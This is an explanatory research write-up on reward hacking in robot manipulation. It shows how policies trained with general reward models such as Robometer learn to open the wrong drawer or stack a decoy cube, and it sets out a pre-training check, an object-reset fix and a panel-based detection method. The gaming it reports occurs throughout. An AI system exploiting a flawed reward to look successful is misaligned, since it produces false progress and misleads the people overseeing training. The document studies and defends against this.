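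The main runs used only Robometer's success probability. Only the runs with Robometer's own recipe also used its progress score. In that recipe, each step subtracts 1 from the reward and adds the predicted progress, until the success probability passes 0.6 and the attempt counts as finished. In a related experiment on the same task, this test accepted 89% of wrong-object failures but only 73% of successes. It would also have ended the wrong-object failures about 60 steps earlier on average, which reduces the total penalty. These experiments show that a reward model trained partly on time labels can cause this failure, but they don't show that the time labels are responsible.

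The effect also appeared on a real Franka arm, although all training was in simulation. Each row covers 120 trials, and the trained policies come from three runs per reward.

| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained with Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained with the true reward | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The two trained groups differed by 14.2 points in wrong-object failures, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25 points, so the direction of the difference is fairly clear but its size is not.

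### Why the accuracy check missed it

A common check on a reward model is whether it scores successes above failures. The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1.

On the initial policy's attempts, Robometer had an AUROC of .850. But this figure combines two very different results. Against wrong-object failures alone the AUROC was .539, barely better than guessing, and against all other failures it was .914. Of the 424 failures, 72 were wrong-object failures and 352 were of other kinds. The overall figure is the average weighted by those numbers:

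(72/424) × .539 + (352/424) × .914 = .850

Most failures were easy to recognise because the arm achieved very little, and these easy cases hid the model's weakness on the lookalikes. The success rate rose during training, so watching it wouldn't have revealed the problem either.

Luo and colleagues then rescored recorded attempts with different instructions. With "pick up the cup", the scores fell almost to zero, so Robometer does respond to the kind of task. With "open the top drawer", however, attempts that opened the middle drawer scored higher on average (.747) than those that opened the top one (.602). RoboReward also scored the wrong drawer higher. Subtracting the score for the top drawer from the score for the middle one still ranks wrong-object failures above successes.

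### How training changes the mix of outcomes

A simple model of training explains how both outcomes can grow. Suppose outcome i has probability qᵢ under the initial policy and pᵢ after training, and the reward model gives it the score rᵢ. Training looks for a high average score but pays a price for moving away from the initial policy. It maximises

Σ pᵢrᵢ − β Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the temperature β sets the price of change. Moving a little probability from outcome j to outcome i changes the total in proportion to

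[rᵢ − β log(pᵢ/qᵢ)] − [rⱼ − β log(pⱼ/qⱼ)]

At the optimum, no such move can help, so the quantity in brackets must be the same for every outcome. Solving for pᵢ gives

pᵢ = qᵢ exp(rᵢ/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training therefore multiplies each outcome's initial share by a weight that grows exponentially with its score.

Here is an example with invented scores, a temperature of 0.25 and initial shares close to those in the drawer experiment:

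| | Success | Wrong drawer | Other failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial share | 17% | 14% | 69% |
| Score | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Weight, exp(score/0.25) | 11.02 | 11.02 | 1.49 |
| Share × weight | 1.87 | 1.54 | 1.03 |
| New share | 42% | 35% | 23% |

The shares of successes and wrong-drawer failures both more than double, while the share of low-scoring failures falls. Wrong-drawer failures become more common even if they score slightly lower than successes. If they score 0.5 instead of 0.6, their share still rises from 14% to 26%. If they score 0.1, like the other failures, their share falls to about 7%.

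When β is large, training changes the policy only a little, and an outcome becomes more common if its average score is above the average for all attempts. That average is only 0.255 in the example, because most attempts at the start of training are poor. The wrong drawer can therefore become more common even if it scores lower than success.

Stronger training favours whatever scores highest. Suppose choosing the wrong drawer scores 0.7 and success scores 0.6. With weaker training, at a temperature of 0.25, success rises from 17% to 36%. With stronger training, at 0.05, it falls to 14% and the wrong drawer takes nearly all the rest. Luo and colleagues saw such a fall in an experiment that left the diffusion policy unchanged and only trained a choice among 24 fixed noise patterns. In two runs with Robometer and the GRPO algorithm, successes out of 64 fell from 12 to 4 and from 10 to 4, while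 wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 and from 14 to 53.

The formula also fits the main drawer experiment reasonably well. The researchers applied it to the initial policy's 512 attempts, choosing β so that the average score rose by as much as it had in training. It predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2 points. Over all eight Robometer runs, the measured increases were 10.0 and 10.2 points. Because β was chosen to match the training results, this comparison tests the predicted mix of outcomes, not the amount of change. The formula can also only reweight behaviour the initial policy already shows, whereas training can produce new behaviour.

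### Predicting the failure before training

The researchers could make predictions in advance for a separate stacking task. The arm has to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby that is either blue or almost the same red. A wrong-object failure here means stacking the decoy.

The initial policy mostly chose a cube by its position on the table. When it stacked the decoy, it usually did so instead of stacking the target, so the researchers compared the scores of these two outcomes rather than comparing each with the average of all attempts. Robometer gave higher scores to stacks of whichever cube was in the second position. With the target in the first position and the near-red decoy in the second, stacking the target scored .55 on average and stacking the decoy .67, so the rule predicted more decoy stacks. With the cubes swapped, the target scored .73 and the decoy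 .52, so the rule predicted no increase in decoy stacks.

In the remaining setting, the target was in the first position and training used both decoys. Robometer distinguished the blue cube from the target more clearly, and its scores for both colours combined favoured the target's position.

| Target's position | Decoy | Prediction | Decoy stacks before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
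| First | Near-red | Increase | 20% | 69% |
| Second | Near-red | No increase | 18% | 0% |
| First | Near-red or blue | No increase | 18% | 0% |

All three predictions were right. Training with the true outcome as the reward removed the decoy stacks in every setting. Robometer also worked well in the two settings without a warning, raising success to 88% and 84%. The same reward model can therefore be useful or harmful depending on which side each of two cubes is on.

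The researchers turned the rule into a check to run before training:

1. Run the initial policy, for 120 to 512 attempts in their studies.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the reward model.
4. Reject the reward if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they compete with.

The check was right in all nine studies, and in seven of them the researchers made the prediction before training. It takes much less work than a training run of 5,040 attempts. It would also have given a warning on the real arm, where Robometer's average score was .59 for the initial policy's wrong-object failures, .34 for successes and .10 for all attempts.

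The result depends on choosing the right comparison in step 4. With the cubes swapped, stacking the decoy scored .52, well above the average of .34 for all attempts. The comparison used for the drawer would have predicted more decoy stacks, but they disappeared. The check also can't find a lookalike failure unless somebody has thought of that kind of failure in advance and labeled it.

### Putting the other objects back

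Luo and colleagues' fix removes the evidence that misleads the reward model. After an attempt, a program restores the simulator to its state at each of the eight frames that Robometer will score. It moves every object that the instruction doesn't name back to its starting position and renders the image again. Robometer then scores the new images with the original instruction. If the arm opened the upper drawer, the new images show that drawer in its starting position and the middle drawer still closed.

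On the initial policy's attempts, this lowered the average score of wrong-object failures from .61 to .19, below the overall average of .27. The average for successes fell only slightly, from .64 to .61. After three training runs, the success rate had risen by 14.1 points and the wrong-object failure rate by 1.9, almost the same as with the true reward. On the real arm, these policies succeeded in 18.3% of trials and had wrong-object failures in 10.8%. In the stacking setting where Robometer had caused the problem, success rose from 19% to 82% and no decoy stacks remained.

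The improvement comes from moving the objects back. When the researchers rendered the images again without moving anything, the policies still learned the wrong behaviour. A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any other object moved more than 1 mm, also failed. The initial drawer policy succeeded in 88 of 512 attempts, but in 85 of those it nudged another drawer past this limit. Training with the rule reduced successes to 25 out of 512.

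The repair needs no outcome labels, but it needs a simulator that can restore and edit past states, so it can't correct rewards while a policy trains on a real robot. It also assumes that only the objects named in the instruction matter. If the robot stacks the right cube but knocks the other one off the table, the program puts the other cube back before Robometer scores the result, so the damage doesn't lower the reward. If the robot has to take the lid off a pot to reach the food, and the instruction names only the food, the program would put the lid back on.

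A classifier trained on simulator labels is an alternative. The one for the drawer task learned from 384 labelled attempts. It raised success by 15.8 points when used as the only reward in six runs from a different initial policy, without increasing wrong-object failures. But it works for only one task, and the main reason to use a general reward model is to avoid that kind of labelling.

### Scoring checkpoints with other models

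Wan and colleagues propose a way to detect reward hacking without a simulator's record of the true outcome. At regular checkpoints during training, researchers would give the attempts that the training reward accepts to a panel of other reward models, which the policy has never trained against. The share that the panel rejects should stay low if the policy is improving at the task and rise if it is only learning to satisfy the training reward.

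They also suggest comparing the improvement on both scores:

(gain in the panel's score) / (gain in the training reward model's score)

If the training score rises by 0.20 between the first and last checkpoints and the panel's score rises by 0.05, the ratio is 0.25, so only a quarter of the gain shows up in the panel's score. A negative ratio means that the panel's score fell while the training score rose. The ratio is unreliable when the training score has hardly changed, so Wan and colleagues recommend reporting both gains as well. They propose this method but haven't tried it on a robot policy.

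The panel helps only if its members make different mistakes from the training reward. In the drawer experiment, RoboReward would have been a poor check on Robometer. On the initial policy's attempts, it gave both successes and wrong-object failures an average score of .95, compared with .79 overall. It would probably have confirmed much of the false improvement. Wan and colleagues also recommend labelling attempts from the first and last checkpoints and reporting how the reward model's error rate changes between them. This takes more work, but a person watching the videos can see which drawer the robot opened.
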